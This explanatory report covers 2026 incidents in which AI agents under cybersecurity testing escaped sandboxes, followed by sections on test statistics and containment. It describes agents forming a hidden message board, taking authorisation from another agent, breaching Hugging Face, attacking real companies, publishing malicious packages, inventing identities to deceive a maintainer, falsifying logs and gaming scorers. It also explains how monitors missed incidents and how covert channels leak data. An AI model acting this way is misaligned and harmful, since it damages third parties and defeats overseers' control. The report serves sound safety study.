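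On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to a test whose agents were using the service as a message board, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents' traffic overloaded the service, and it failed. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for the response did not yet know about the board or understand its importance.

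After the messages were erased, agents still had impossible tasks and a shared service, the conditions that had produced the messages. By the end of 8 July, they had set up at least two new boards. Wijk and colleagues, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, found that the agent behind the main board did not know about another board that agents had started using about five hours earlier.

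The board was therefore more than a single lucky discovery, but the discoveries were not fully independent, because OpenAI had trained the model behind most of these agents during the weeks the first board existed. That training had sometimes rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate.

By the end of June, OpenAI had enough information to predict that agents would find ways round the rule against communicating. An attack on Hugging Face would have been harder to predict, although OpenAI's later investigation found that agents had used other people's Hugging Face credentials as early as May.

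### From a request for help to an intrusion

The July test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve hidden data, called the flag, as proof. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran OpenAI's public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

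The first message on the main board asked for ideas about a task that the agent had concluded was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours the group had grown to 76 agents. Many more joined when OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July, so the size of the group depended partly on how many agents OpenAI supplied. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. These agents made up at most about 6% of all the agents in the test, so someone who watched only a handful could easily have missed the activity entirely.

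The agents divided up the work. One with a large remaining budget took over as coordinator from the agent that had started the board, and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with this coordinator. Agents also developed conventions for pausing work, vetoing proposals and claiming control of shared tools.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results might help the others. "Recruiters" looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. No one at OpenAI had designed this arrangement, and it did not always work well. In one message, an agent complained that others were blocking its work and had ignored requests to pause.

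The agents got past the isolation meant to keep them off the Internet and entered Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was responsible.

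OpenAI also did not know that its agents were involved when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alarm about OpenAI's systems led to an investigation, which on 20 July linked its agents to the intrusion. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July, ten days after the intrusion began.

Many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, so it is unclear how far they would have gone. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why the agents stopped. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material left from the earlier activity and used it to regain control of the shared service.

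### Taking instructions from one another

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. The agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. The second agent had no authority to give permission, and the first did not check whether it did.

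Other agents refused to take part. One called the activity on the board "clearly unethical", and another vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a data set.

The refusal rate is uncertain. Wijk and colleagues report that over 90% of 533 agents active on the board quickly joined the attack. But they counted only agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, which excludes any that read the messages and soon left. About 58% of all 1,200 participants joined, but this figure understates agents' willingness if some had stopped running before they could join.

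### Two explanations of the attack

OpenAI identified four patterns that contributed to the incident:

- **Reward hacking**, in which an agent earns a good score in a way its designers did not intend.
- **Persistence** on tasks that seemed impossible.
- **Unauthorised communication** between agents.
- **Adopting goals** from other agents.

The evidence for the second pattern is particularly good. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved before. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

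A task that nobody has solved may still be solvable. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, which is more than the share of unsolved tasks. One possible explanation is that models obtained some correct flags by other routes, since OpenAI's scoring did not check how they got them.

OpenAI also reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model. As the run went on, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks and shared information they were not supposed to share. OpenAI calls the incident "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", but its own findings suggest that training had made several of those events more likely. The online commentary *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public* goes further and describes a feedback loop in which models trained while the board was active learned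 from it to misbehave. The timing is consistent with this, but nobody has published an experiment comparing models trained with and without a board.

Accounts differ on what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and said they had entered Hugging Face's database to obtain answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Many had already concluded that their tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to look for legitimate solutions.

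Within hours of starting the board, the agents found a way to work out the flag for any task. But they had read ExploitGym's published paper and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had used the specified flaw. OpenAI's version did not check this, so any of these agents could have submitted its flag and received full marks, and the days of further work did not improve their scores.

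OpenAI's August account includes this mistake, though it still lists looking for solutions online as a primary cause. Someone who knew exactly how OpenAI scored the test might have expected agents to cheat on the first day and stop. But predicting the attack would have required knowing what the agents wrongly believed about the scoring, and that they would spread this belief to one another.

### How independent the outside investigation was

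Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access, including about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. Their investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, OpenAI's safeguards, or OpenAI's response. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

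The three researchers could not read all the material in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. These agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The researchers could not rule out that the model had misled them. Their message counts are probably more reliable than their descriptions of motives.

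The agents had also falsified some records to deceive a scorer they imagined. At least 96 of the transcripts contain false entries, all apparently small tests. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues found altered output in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, so either the two statements refer to different records or one of them is wrong.

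### A connection left open at Anthropic

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records for agents that had reached the Internet from tests that should have been sealed off. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents, which involved six runs. In each of those six runs, a single agent was looking for a flag in a fictional company's network. Irregular, an outside firm, had built the tests. The instructions said there was no Internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

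In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, found a real company with the same name and broke into that company's systems. It gained access to several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, and 15 real systems installed it in about an hour. In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

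Anthropic initially thought the models had mistaken everything they could reach for part of a simulation. It judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its designers intend. It was cautiously optimistic because the newest of the three models was the one that had stopped.

New evidence weakened both conclusions within six weeks. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set of runs with Internet access that its first search had missed. One of these runs contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. The first search had covered only runs that Anthropic believed could have reached the Internet, so it relied on the same mistaken assumptions about access that had allowed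 the incidents to happen.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs, and nothing else of similar severity. This makes it less likely that many such incidents remain undiscovered. It is weaker evidence about subtle incidents, because Anthropic also found that some of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning led those monitors to classify the environment as simulated.

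### What Mythos 5 made of the evidence

In September, Anthropic withdrew its claim that the models had simply believed they were in a simulation, writing that it had relied too much on their stated beliefs. It instead attributed the incidents to recklessness in pursuing a task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

The best evidence comes from experiments in which Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 partway through an incident and changed what it could see. When the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it continued about as often as before. It stopped only when the evidence that the environment was real was unambiguous. Other copies that were shown individual outputs from the run without the history were much more likely to recognise that the outputs came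 from a real system.

A false belief therefore cannot fully explain Mythos 5's behaviour. The same method gave a different result for Opus 4.7, which had identified its target as a real company but assumed that the attack was allowed. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

The internal research model's decision to stop turned out to be partly luck. In most of the reruns it carried on attacking.

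Anthropic also built a simulated version of such a test, which could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so these rates may not apply to real systems.

### Deliberate Internet access in the British tests

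AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes agents that could reach the Internet without escaping, because AISI had given them access so that they could download tools. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

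In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive people. AISI detected the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alarm. AISI has found no resulting harm.

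Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included such actions, compared with one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests a real difference between the models, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity.

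Some of the agents also had faulty instructions that made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the rules, similar to OpenAI's impossible tasks and the targets that Anthropic's agents could not reach. The faulty instructions do not fully explain the misbehaviour, because agents in other runs misbehaved even though they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

### The dispute over causes

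Some people regard the incidents mainly as operational failures. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, told Ramesh that OpenAI had assessed the risk once, at the start, although an agent can gain new abilities during a long task and so create new risks. He said this three days after the first disclosure, and OpenAI's later account of the warnings it missed supports his criticism.

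OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. The estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), OpenAI's models were also given Internet access by mistake in tests at Irregular, and they too broke into a real website, one with the same name as a fictional company. Because two developers' models made nearly the same mistake in similar conditions, the test conditions were clearly part of the cause.

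But better operations would only have kept the agents away from real systems. They would not explain why agents took actions they recognised as unauthorised, or why Mythos 5 continued when Anthropic strengthened the evidence that its targets were real. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI in the newsletter thezvi, objects that OpenAI misunderstands the problem by treating it as practical engineering. Besides improving its security, OpenAI is changing how it trains its models, for example by rewarding them for stopping safely when a task is broken. Mowshowitz doubts whether such improvements will be enough for more capable models.

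All seven of Anthropic's runs involved an agent working alone, so group dynamics cannot explain why agents cross such boundaries, but they do help explain the scale of the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. They add that some of the coordination may have been a distraction, and that the group looked for a general method of fooling the scorer but never found one.

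Semafor's *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) notes that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel controversially called the agents a "civilization". The word suggests more permanence and common purpose than the records show, but the agents did have roles, conventions and disputes that nobody had designed.

The evidence best supports a combination of these causes. Mistakes in setting up and supervising the tests gave agents the opportunity to get out, their training left them willing to use it, and at OpenAI the message board turned many separate attempts into one large attack.

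These incidents don't show how often agents in ordinary use would behave this way, because OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all switched off safeguards that normally block dangerous requests in order to measure what the models could do. In later tests, OpenAI found that its usual product instructions and surrounding software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. Those were the company's own preliminary experiments, run after it knew what to look for. Such figures are also limited evidence because they rest on rare events in test runs. The changes to containment that followed are too recent to have much of a record.

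METR may provide further outside evidence. In August, METR (2026) wrote that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents attacking third parties. In September, Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the incident period. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that METR's researchers would have the same access to internal systems as employees. AISI also plans a review by METR, but in August the two were still settling its scope.

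## What testing can show before release

Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal how badly its models would misbehave in these incidents. This is partly because a clean test record shows less than most people assume, and partly because no number of runs can reveal a failure that the test conditions never provoke.

### What a clean record shows

If a program fails in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. When p is small, this is close to e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about three. If the failure rate were above 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%, so statisticians treat 3/n as the 95% upper limit on the rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule of three to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular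 complication. The rule works well for more than 30 runs.

After 1,000 runs without a failure, a designer still cannot rule out a failure rate of three in 1,000, or about 3,000 failures in a million uses. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take three million runs without a failure. These rates are upper limits, and the program may never fail.

The rule also assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the upper limit doubles to 6/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm, how many patients it included and for how long. Duration matters for AI agents too, because the runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved about 10 to 34 hours of work, and even a large number of one-hour tests might have missed the problem.

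### Six runs in 141,006

Anthropic's first search found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a test of 10,000 independent runs would have about a 65% chance of including no such access.

But four of the six runs shared one scenario and attacked the same company, so the six were not independent. If they had been, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about one in 64,000 to one in 11,000. Counting the four as a single event leaves three events and widens the interval to between one in 228,000 and one in 16,000. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because one outside firm built all the tests involved.

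Repeating the same scenarios can make a test look much larger than it is. Suppose a developer runs 100 scenarios 100 times each and sees no failures. If the runs are independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000 runs. If the scenario alone determines whether the agent fails, the developer has made only 100 observations, and the limit is about 3 in 100 similar scenarios.

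The rate also depends on which runs one counts, because a model can fail very rarely on average but very often in the few situations that provoke failure. The seven runs in Anthropic's wider search amount to one in 69 million transcripts, but in many of those transcripts nobody had told the agent to attack anything. In the simulated test that could be solved only by breaking the rules, Anthropic recorded severely harmful actions by Mythos 5 in 82% of runs.

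### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents, in software for aircraft and nuclear plants. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this requirement would run, on average, for about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see a failure.

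Fixing bugs during testing does not make the required testing time practical. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed one bug, and on 0.08% after they removed six. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, and found far more shared failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Programmers working apart can still make similar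 mistakes, as identical AI agents do.

Even a very long test may not reveal that versions of a program fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent failures would coincide about once in three billion hours. If they actually coincide once in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years has about a 92% chance of showing no joint failures. That result would seem to confirm an estimate more than 300 times too optimistic.

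Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If an observer starts with no particular opinion about a program's reliability and sees it run for t hours without failing, they should put the chance of another s hours without failure at about t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without failure, the observer can therefore be only 50% confident of another 1,000. To be 99% confident of the next 1,000, they would need to have seen 99,000.

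### Evidence besides testing

Measurement can still be useful, because these results concern extreme targets. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that rarely receive an input and can be tested much faster than they operate. A developer can run thousands of copies of an AI agent at once, but can do little to speed up each run if every action depends on the results of the last.

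Conservative design can reduce how much engineers have to prove by testing. For example, they can pair a complex program with a backup simple enough that they are nearly certain it has no faults. If the complex program fails once in 10,000 demands, and there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the backup contains any fault, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most about one in ten million. Multiplying the two probabilities is reasonable because the second is the chance that the backup has a fault, not how often it fails. Engineers get the second probability from judgement or a proof.

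Experience with similar systems also helps, provided that the new program and its uses are similar enough. This is hard to judge for AI models, and one version's record can be a poor guide to the next version's behaviour. In simulated tasks that an agent could not finish without breaking out of its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to break out in 59% of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, never did.

Small differences in test scores can also matter. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, but only one had practised respecting limits, such as accepting that a task was impossible. The version without this practice scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than the variation between earlier training runs. Employees found this version more usable, so Anthropic chose it. Anthropic now thinks leaving out the practice was a mistake that probably contributed to the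 model's unusually bad behaviour.

### What more runs do not fix

Before the incidents, Anthropic's tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Running the existing tests a million more times would not have covered that case. If one use in 10,000 involves a condition that the tests leave out, and the agent always fails under that condition, it will fail 100 times in a million uses, however many tests it passed beforehand.

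Test results can also differ sharply between situations that look alike. Anthropic restarted several models just before a harmful step in the incident transcripts. Opus 5 declined to continue the attack almost every time when given Mythos 5's transcript, but almost never when given the internal research model's. Testing with only one of these transcripts would have shown little about how Opus 5 would behave with the other.

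Some effects are unlikely to appear in a test unless the group is large. A group of ten agents contains 45 pairs, while a group of 700, about the number that attacked Hugging Face, contains 244,650. If each pair has a one-in-a-million chance per day of a harmful interaction, a 100-day test with ten agents has less than a 0.5% chance of showing one. The larger group would have one about every four days on average. This calculation assumes that pairs act independently, so it leaves out imitation and tipping points, which can make large groups even less predictable.

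### When a model recognises the test

A test is also a poor guide if a model recognises it and behaves differently. Some Avida programs behaved differently in tests even though they had no awareness. AI researchers call the ability to tell a test from real use evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each family of closed models scored highest in that family.

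Some of this skill may have come from irrelevant clues. Every judge found real transcripts written by Claude models more natural than those written by other models. Li and colleagues also measured only whether models could recognise a test when asked, not whether they did so unprompted or changed their behaviour as a result.

Reading a model's reasoning does not reliably show whether it has noticed a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six models whose internal workings are open to researchers. All six had internal signals that distinguished tests from real conversations better than chance, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had noticed a test. The strength of the internal signal hardly predicted which answers would mention a test. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined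 to assess an advanced model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned a test also refused more requests and earned inflated safety scores. An obviously harmful request may prompt both the mention and the refusal, so this correlation does not show that one caused the other. Experiments that alter the models are better evidence. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Abdelnabi and Salem changed models' safety-related behaviour by manipulating their awareness of being tested, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. Schoen and colleagues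 found that adding or removing written reasoning about a test changed how often models acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues made similar changes to other models' reasoning and found at most small effects on their answers.

These findings can all be true, because the studies used different models and measured different behaviour. An internal signal may also affect a model's actions even when its written remarks about a test do not. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests. By adjusting its internal signals, they made it behave during a test as it did with real users. This could be a useful check, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack.

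A model can look more dangerous when it recognises a test. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions only in runs where it had concluded that some part of the situation was fake. Such a test may overstate how often the model would cause harm when it believes its setting is real. But during the actual incident, Mythos 5 mistook the real Internet for a simulation, so testers cannot simply discount the result.

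Passing every test is weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise even some of the tests. Suppose a model passes 10,000 independent tests but recognises 80% of them as tests, and would pass those however it behaves in real use. Only the other 2,000 are informative, so the upper limit on its real failure rate is 1,500 in a million, not 300 in a million. A tester who does not know which tests the model recognised cannot make this correction.

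### How far developers test groups

Developers publish their safety test results in reports called system cards. In August 2026, Anderson found that these reports contained almost no tests of groups of agents. The exceptions were Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses, and some basic tests of group abilities in the card for Opus 5. Neither tests conditions much like those of 700 agents sharing a message board.

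A test of one agent may reveal a tendency that would be dangerous in a group, but it cannot show how the group would develop. For example, Anthropic's simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face tested one model at a time, though the model could find notes that other agents had supposedly left. None of the eight released models tested carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to game its scores did so in 38% of runs, which suggests that the test can detect a model with that tendency. The test could not show whether agents that refuse alone would still refuse when hundreds of others were urging them on.

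In September, Anthropic said it was adapting its tests to include groups of agents, impossible tasks and runs with thousands of steps.

### Simulation, staged release and monitored trials

Simulation lets developers study rare or dangerous conditions without waiting for them to arise. It is better for comparing models or finding a particular weakness than for estimating how often failures will occur in real use. In Anthropic's simulations, an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the measured rates of it were probably higher than they would have been in a fixed environment.

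A monitored trial replaces some simulated conditions with real ones, but its usefulness depends on the monitor. One of the monitors that would have missed the Mythos 5 incident flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could see the model's misleading written reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic hid that reasoning. In the incident with the internal research model, the monitor detected the harm only after the model had described it in its reasoning. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have caught both incidents, though a future one might escape both checks.

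In a staged release, a developer starts with a few users and expands only if nothing goes wrong. After n uses without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/n. Whatever the value of n, the developer should be prepared for up to about 30 failures if the next stage is ten times as large, or about six if it is twice as large. Expanding more slowly therefore limits the harm from unexpected failures, as long as failures are independent and the developer can stop the program after the first few.

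These conditions may not hold for a self-replicating program. The size of a stage limits only how many copies the designer releases, and the program can then make more. Repeated trials can also fail to reveal the risk of a large outbreak. If the reproduction number is 1.1, there is about a 38% chance that five separate trials, each starting from one copy, would all die out early, and the next copy could still start a large outbreak.

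Slow detection makes this worse. AISI took three days to notice its agents' unauthorised activity. If the number of copies of a program doubled every six hours, it would grow about 4,000-fold in that time.

Withdrawing a program also does not undo what its copies have already done. The public library removed Mythos 5's malicious package within an hour, but the model used credentials from a system that had installed the package to enter a security company's database. A developer can switch off a closed model that misbehaves during a staged release, but it cannot recall model files that people have downloaded, so it has to complete any stages before it publishes the files.

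## What sandboxes and other containment can guarantee

Since testing cannot rule out every failure, designers also limit where a program can run, what it can reach and how far it can spread. These limits, called containment, can hold even when nobody can predict what the program will do, but each depends on conditions that the designer must ensure separately.

### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to run someone else's program on confidential data without letting the program pass the data to the program's owner. Suppose a company uses an outside firm's program to work out its taxes. The company can stop the program from saving files or sending messages. But the firm still needs a copy of the bill, and the program could encode a little of the company's data in the amount charged. The program could also vary how heavily it uses the machine,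 so that another program running at the same time could read a message from the changes in speed.

Lampson distinguished three kinds of channel through which a program can leak data: storage channels, such as files; legitimate channels, which are outputs such as the bill; and covert channels, which are side effects such as changes in the machine's speed. A covert channel may be slow and noisy, but with a suitable code it can carry any message unless the program has no effect at all on the machine.

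A program that remembers nothing between runs and never calls another program cannot leak information. Lampson considered this rule "quite impractical", because even routine requests to the operating system can carry information. He proposed instead letting the program call only trusted programs or ones under the same restrictions, and having the operating system control everything outsiders could observe, for example by slowing the program to a fixed pace. This works only if somebody has found every channel through which information could leak, and Lampson doubted that this could be done rigorously in a system of even moderate complexity.

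Limiting the speed of leakage is easier than preventing it entirely, but it protects only large secrets and does almost nothing for small ones. At one bit per second, a program would need about 36,500 years to copy out a 144-gigabyte AI model, but just over four minutes to copy out a 256-bit encryption key.

The message board that OpenAI's agents made in a software-package service was a storage channel. Lampson thought operating systems could block such channels fairly easily, and that the hard part was finding them all.

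### What isolation costs

Cohen concluded that only isolation was provably safe against viruses, but a group of users can be isolated as a whole. If groups exchange nothing with one another, a virus cannot leave the group in which it starts. Cohen compares this to giving each group its own computer.

Suppose 1,000 users are split into 20 groups of 50 and can share files only within their group. A virus can reach at most 50 of them, but about 95% of the pairs who could once share files no longer can. The limit fails if people belong to more than one group. One person in two groups lets a virus reach 99 users, and if each group shares a member with the next, it can reach everyone. Cohen noted that users of military systems often had access to several compartments at once.

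Another sure method is to stop machines from running what they receive. A mail system that can only display messages cannot catch a virus, but nobody can develop software on it. Cohen also combined two existing sets of rules, one that kept secrets from less trusted users and one that kept untrusted programs from more trusted users. When both used the same levels, viruses could not cross between levels, but nobody could write a program for everyone to use. Isolation gives the strongest guarantee, but Cohen thought it unacceptable for people who wanted to benefit from the work of others, so it is also the protection users have most reason to undo.

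### What each kind of sandbox shares

Sandboxes differ mainly in what the program inside shares with everything outside. A process sandbox runs a program with fewer permissions on an ordinary operating system. The program still shares the hardware, often some files, and the kernel, which is the core of the operating system and controls access to memory, files and the network. A container gives a program its own view of files, other programs and the network, but containers on one machine still share a kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can expose them all.

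A virtual machine has its own kernel and shares only the hardware and the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer among several virtual ones. A hypervisor usually offers programs fewer services than a full kernel does, so it tends to have fewer flaws that they can exploit. A physically separate network shares no machines or cables with the outside, but people still carry equipment between the two, which is how Stuxnet could reach a plant with no direct Internet connection.

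None of these boundaries helps if the program is allowed to use a service with wider access than its own. According to OpenAI, two agents in the July test gained control of the virtual machine around their containers. When one then tried to reach the Internet, separate network controls stopped it, but it got out through the package service. OpenAI had tested this sandbox beforehand.

Researchers who study real worms can combine physical isolation with a harmless program. For *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, Twycross and Williamson (2003) worked in a secure laboratory with no connection to any other network. They also wrote a test worm that sent no code and could only switch on a copy they had already installed on the target machine. Even if the laboratory's isolation had failed, the worm could not have spread to a machine they had not prepared.

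### A kernel with a proof

Process sandboxes and containers depend on the kernel being free of errors, which nobody has proved for a kernel as large as Linux, with its tens of millions of lines of code. The smaller seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of verified code, and according to the seL4 project, machine-checked proofs establish that this code does exactly what its specification describes. In some configurations, further proofs show that one program cannot change another's data, obstruct its use of resources or obtain its information without permission.

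seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proofs leave out. On Arm processors, the kernel includes about 340 lines of hand-written machine-level code that the engineers assume to be correct, and another 1,200 lines or so that start the system. The hardware has to work as its makers specify. Devices that can write directly to memory must be absent or behave properly, because one that misbehaves could overwrite the kernel. The proof of confidentiality covers storage channels inside the kernel but not timing channels, so it leaves open some of the covert channels that worried Lampson.

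The guarantee also depends on the system's configuration. If a designer lets two components write to each other's memory, the kernel will not isolate them. In some configurations, a verified program sets up the permissions from a written description, which rules out mistakes in that step, but the description may still be wrong. Proofs establish what someone has stated, "not necessarily what you mean" (seL4). If a designer gave an AI agent access to a package service that could reach the Internet, even a flawless kernel would let the agent use that service.

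The project has reported no failure of functional correctness in verified code since it finished that proof in 2009. Since then, developers have found small defects in every class of code the proofs don't cover, and others in unverified versions of the kernel, such as the multicore version. The project is describing its own product, but the pattern is good evidence for the proofs because the defects appeared in code they don't cover.

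### Slowing a worm down

A sandbox limits what one program can reach. Other measures are meant to slow a worm's spread between machines once some are infected. Williamson proposed one in *Throttling Viruses* (2002), based on the observation that an infected machine tries to contact as many different machines as possible, whereas a normal one contacts few new machines and often returns to the same ones.

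In the version of the throttle that Twycross and Williamson tested, a machine can freely contact the five others it has contacted most recently. Requests to contact any other machine wait in a queue, which releases one address per second. If 100 requests are waiting, the throttle blocks all new connections. A false alarm therefore usually only delays a connection briefly. Early trials on researchers' own computers brought no complaints.

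The throttle stopped the Nimda worm on an infected machine in a quarter of a second, after one connection. It took 5.4 seconds to stop a test worm that tried 20 connections per second. But a throttle restrains only the machine it runs on, so its effect on an outbreak depends on how many machines have one. Without throttles, Nimda took just over 20 minutes on average to infect all 16 machines in the laboratory. Throttles on a quarter or half of the machines did not slow it. With throttles on three-quarters, the worm had reached about half the machines after 20 minutes and had not reached them all after 70. When every machine had a throttle, Nimda could not spread.

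The traffic results were better, with throttles on half of the machines cutting the worm's traffic by more than half. That would matter for a worm like Slammer, which does most of its damage by congesting networks.

Moore, Shannon and colleagues (*Internet Quarantine*, 2003) estimated that throttles on every machine could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten, but that its growth would still be exponential. The second version of Code Red took about six hours to infect half its eventual victims. At a tenth of the speed, it would have taken two and a half days, long enough for many owners to install a patch. A limit on the total number of addresses each copy may try, such as the one Sellke and colleagues simulated, can end an outbreak by bringing the reproduction number below one.

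### How fast a quarantine has to be

Moore and colleagues simulated two kinds of quarantine against a worm like Code Red. The simulation had 360,000 vulnerable machines, and each copy of the worm tried to infect other machines ten times per second. One method blocks all traffic from machines known to be infected. The other blocks any message that contains the worm's code. The researchers counted a quarantine as fully effective if, in 95% of simulated outbreaks, no more than 1% of vulnerable machines were infected within 24 hours.

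If everyone took part, blocking infected machines worked only when the system reacted to each new infection within 20 minutes. Only one address in about 11,930 belonged to a vulnerable machine, so a copy making ten attempts per second took about 20 minutes to find a victim. A faster reaction kept the reproduction number, the average number of new copies each copy made, below one. Against Slammer, the same method would have had only seconds to react to each new infection.

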